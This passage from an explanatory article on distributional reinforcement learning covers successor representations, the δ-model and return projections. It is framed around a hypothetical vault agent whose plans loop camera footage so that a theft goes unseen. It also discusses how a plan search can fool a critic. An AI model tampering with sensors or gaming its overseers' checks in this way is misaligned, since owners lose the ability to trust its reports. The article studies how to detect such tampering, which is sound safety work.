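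They also compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of stored experience. With a hand of 7 against a dealer's 5, the second agent's map overstated the chance of going bust after taking a card, which explained why this agent tended to stop too early. The belief map showed what the agent had wrongly learned to expect, which is close to what the vault's owner wants to know. A simulation of future games would instead have shown what was likely to happen.

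The guarantee is weaker for neural networks. They start with random weights, so the equation doesn't hold at first, and training only makes it approximately true. The belief map also comes from a second network with its own errors, so it might not match whatever the first network uses to calculate values. Agreement between the two networks' Q-values wouldn't show that the map matches, because many different maps give the same Q-value.

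Yau and colleagues suggest handling larger problems by predicting visits to concepts instead of individual states. A chess program might explain a move by predicting that it will lead to a pinned knight. For the vault, the obvious concept is "the diamond is on the pedestal", but training the predictor would require a way to tell when the concept applied.

### The distribution of occupancy

The successor representation averages over runs, just as a scalar critic does. Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024), in *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation*, removed the average. In a single run, the share of discounted time spent in state x is

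M(x) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ 1[Sₜ = x]

where the bracketed term is 1 if the agent is in x at step t and 0 otherwise. The list of these shares for all states is the run's occupancy. It is random because the run is random, and its probability distribution is the distributional successor measure.

Their illustration is a T-shaped maze. The agent walks to the fork, then goes backwards with probability 1/6, right with 1/2 or left with 1/3. In a simplified version, the agent starts one step from the fork, and each of the three directions leads in one step to a dead end, where the agent stays forever. With γ = 0.9, the occupancies are as follows.

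| Direction | Probability | Start | Fork | Back end | Right end | Left end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards | 1/6 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Left | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Average over runs | | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.135 | 0.405 | 0.27 |

The first three rows and their probabilities are the distributional successor measure for the starting state. The last row is the successor representation. To get the return distribution for any fixed rewards, calculate

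G = Σₓ M(x) r(x) / (1 − γ)

for each possible occupancy. If each step in the right end earns 1, each step in the left end costs 1, and the other states earn nothing, the return is 8.1 with probability 1/2, 0 with probability 1/6 and −8.1 with probability 1/3. The successor representation gives only the mean, 1.35. It would give the same mean if every run divided its time among all three ends in the proportions of the last row, and then the return would always be 1.35.

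This ambiguity exists only for someone who sees a single row of the successor representation. The row for the right end would assign all the time to the right end itself, which shows that the agent never leaves. Wiltzer and colleagues prove that the successor representation for all states determines the transition probabilities under the agent's policy. With finitely many states, these are

P = [I − (1 − γ)Ψ⁻¹] / γ

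where I is the identity matrix. Since the transition probabilities determine everything else about the runs, the distributional version contains nothing that someone couldn't calculate from an exact and complete successor representation. Its advantage is practical, because this calculation is intractable in large environments. The formula also recovers only what happens under the agent's own policy, not what other actions would do.

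The formula for G requires fixed rewards because occupancy can lose the order of events. Wiltzer and colleagues give an example with γ ≈ 0.618, where one visit to a state at step 1 counts for as much discounted time as two visits at steps 2 and 3. If each visit gives an independent random reward with variance 1, the return has a variance of 0.38 with the single visit and 0.20 with the two later visits. Such ties cannot occur in finite runs when γ is 0.9, for the same reason as with sequences of rewards.

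### Learning several possible futures

To learn the distribution, Wiltzer and colleagues built the δ-model, a set of generative networks that each represent one possible occupancy. Each network turns random noise into samples of the states the agent would visit in that future. Every network has the same probability, so representing the T-maze exactly would take six networks, with one for going backwards, three for going right and two for going left.

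The first test of the δ-model used four networks and a million training updates, in a square grid where wind pushes the agent towards the corner of its current quadrant. For an agent that moved at random, the four networks predicted distinct futures, while separately trained ordinary models of expected visits all predicted roughly the same average.

They also compared two policies under rewards the model had not trained on. For one reward function, the first policy had the higher mean return, but the second had the higher average over the worst 40% of runs. The δ-model ranked the policies correctly on both measures. It also correctly predicted how many runs would enter a region that had become forbidden after training. An owner could use such a model to predict how often a policy would encounter a newly discovered danger without retraining the model, as long as the model's states recorded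 that danger.

The second test used a swinging pendulum, 51 networks and three million updates. For four reward functions not used in training, the δ-model predicted return distributions much closer to those from real runs than the alternatives did. One alternative predicted one step at a time and accumulated errors over long runs. Another put all its probability on the true mean return, so the δ-model could beat it only by getting the spread of returns roughly right.

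### One return distribution as one projection

Occupancy also shows what a set of ordinary distributional critics could reveal if each had a different reward function. Take a fixed policy and starting state, and number the states from 1 to N. If M = (M₁, …, M_N) is the random occupancy and r = (r₁, …, r_N) lists the rewards, then

(1 − γ)G = r₁M₁ + … + r_N M_N = r · M

Apart from scaling, the return is the projection of M onto the direction r. A distributional critic therefore learns the distribution of just one projection of the occupancy. The Cramér–Wold theorem, a result in probability theory from 1936, states that the distributions of all such projections together determine the distribution of the vector. For occupancy, the main step of the proof is

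φ(r) = E[exp(i r · M)] = E[exp(i(1 − γ)G)]

where i is the square root of −1. For each r, the right-hand side depends only on the return distribution for that reward function. Together the values of φ(r) form the characteristic function of M, and two different distributions never have the same characteristic function. The return distributions for all reward functions thus contain exactly the same information as the distribution of occupancy.

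The camera and the scale are a small example. The two separate critics give the projections onto (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the same for GUARD and PATCHY LOOP. But the projection onto (1, 1), the sum of the signals, differs. Under GUARD the sum is 2 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, while under PATCHY LOOP it is 2 with probability 0.8 and 1 otherwise.

The return distributions must all describe the same policy, so critics from agents trained separately for each reward function would not work. The theorem also assumes nothing about which occupancies are possible. Someone who already knows the possible runs can use fewer reward functions, and one may be enough, as with the random rewards that give every sequence of states a different return.

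Debes and Tuytelaars use projections to reduce the computation needed for training. Their critic outputs sample return vectors, called particles. Directly comparing n predicted particles with n target particles can take on the order of n³ log n operations. Instead, they project both sets onto random directions, compare them along each line and average the results, which takes about n log n operations per direction. With 1,000 particles and 100 directions, this reduces the work by a factor of roughly 10,000. They prove that if the one-dimensional comparison is zero only for identical distributions, the same is true of the average over all directions.

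Even with the distribution of occupancy under every plan, the owner couldn't tell whether SEALED BOX would have saved the diamond on the nights when GUARD fails. As *Joint MDPs and Reinforcement Learning in Coupled-Dynamics Environments* (2026) explains, a standard model of an environment specifies what may follow each action separately, but not how the outcomes of two alternative actions are related.

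### The cost of predicting more

A critic needs more outputs to make richer predictions. The table shows how many numbers it would have to store for each starting state in a problem with 500 states, such as the taxi simulation that Yau and colleagues used in another test.

| Prediction | Numbers for each starting state |
|---|---|
| Mean return | 1 |
| Return distribution, 51 atoms | 51 |
| Joint distribution of two signals, 51 × 51 grid | 2,601 |
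| Joint distribution of three signals, 51 × 51 × 51 grid | 132,651 |
| Expected occupancy | 500 |
| Distribution of occupancy, 51 possible futures | 25,500 |

Neural networks don't need a table entry for every state, but they can still get large. To balance a pole on a cart, Yau and colleagues used a value network with two outputs and a belief network with 648. The pendulum experiment took a lot of computation even though two numbers, an angle and a speed, describe the pendulum's state. Each update used 32 transitions, and for each transition the loss compared 51 predicted futures with 51 targets, using 32 sampled states from each. That is about 2.7 million comparisons per transition, not counting comparisons within each set. Camera images as states would require much larger networks.

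Particles avoid the very rapid growth of a grid as signals are added. For one idealised particle method, Wiltzer and colleagues proved an error bound that grows only moderately with the number of signals. But when they trained particles in the usual way on 100 small random environments with two signals, adding particles helped little, possibly because the particles got stuck in poor positions. A grid-based critic kept improving as they added atoms.

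Equally likely particles also share QR-DQN's difficulty with rare events. With 128 particles, tampering that happened one night in 200 would appear either impossible or more than 1.5 times as common as it was. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Haußmann and Kandemir, 2026) proposes a critic that learns the shape of the distribution at several levels of blurring and can generate as many sample returns as needed. This critic estimated an event with a probability of 0.005 much better than particle critics did.

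This method has trouble when returns take only a few exact values, as they do in the vault. Haußmann and Kandemir therefore include a rule that falls back on the particles in such cases, which would probably bring back the problem with rare tampering.

### Camera frames or true states

Occupancy can reveal what happened to the diamond only if the states record it. Suppose that any theft or playback failure happens halfway through the night, and that the camera shows only whether there is a diamond on the pedestal. The table measures occupancy as an undiscounted share of the night.

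| Plan | Share of the night when the camera shows a diamond | Share of the night when the diamond is in place |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD | 1 (probability 0.9) or 0.5 (0.1) | 1 (probability 0.9) or 0.5 (0.1) |
| SEALED BOX | 1 always | 1 always |
| FAULTY LOOP | 1 (probability 0.9) or 0.5 (0.1) | 0.5 always |
| PERFECT LOOP | 1 always | 0.5 always |

In the column for camera frames, GUARD matches FAULTY LOOP, and SEALED BOX matches PERFECT LOOP. Predicting the whole distribution of occupancy over frames would not separate either pair. The column for true states separates the honest plans from the loops.

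A more detailed prediction would help if it contained evidence of the tampering. If the playback repeated the hour from two to three on the wall clock, the agent would spend twice as long as usual in frames that show a time between two and three, and no time in frames that show the following hour. Occupancy over frames would preserve this difference. But a footage predictor would also show the repeated hour, and in order, so the owner would still be at Christiano and colleagues' starting point.

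To learn occupancy over true states, the critic needs to train on them. Every update to a belief map adds 1 for the current state, and every update to a δ-model includes the current state in its target. If nothing records whether the stone on the pedestal is real, nobody can calculate those targets. A much narrower critic that predicts only whether the diamond will really be there in the morning also needs that fact to be measured, because its training target is the true answer.

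The critic needs the measurement during training but not afterwards. If an inspector tested the stone every morning for 1,000 nights, the critic could learn to predict the results, but it would see only about five examples of any tampering that happened one night in 200. As with reward tags, it would also learn the inspector's mistakes. Designers could get more examples from a simulator, which always records where the diamond is, but the predictions would be reliable in the real vault only if the simulated tampering resembled real tampering.

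Unlike adding a tag to the reward, predicting a signal gives the agent no reason to interfere with the inspector, because the agent earns nothing for the signal. This advantage weakens if the owner uses the predictions to decide which plans to allow. A search through enough plans may find one that the critic wrongly predicts will keep the diamond safe, just as the original search found plans that fooled the camera.
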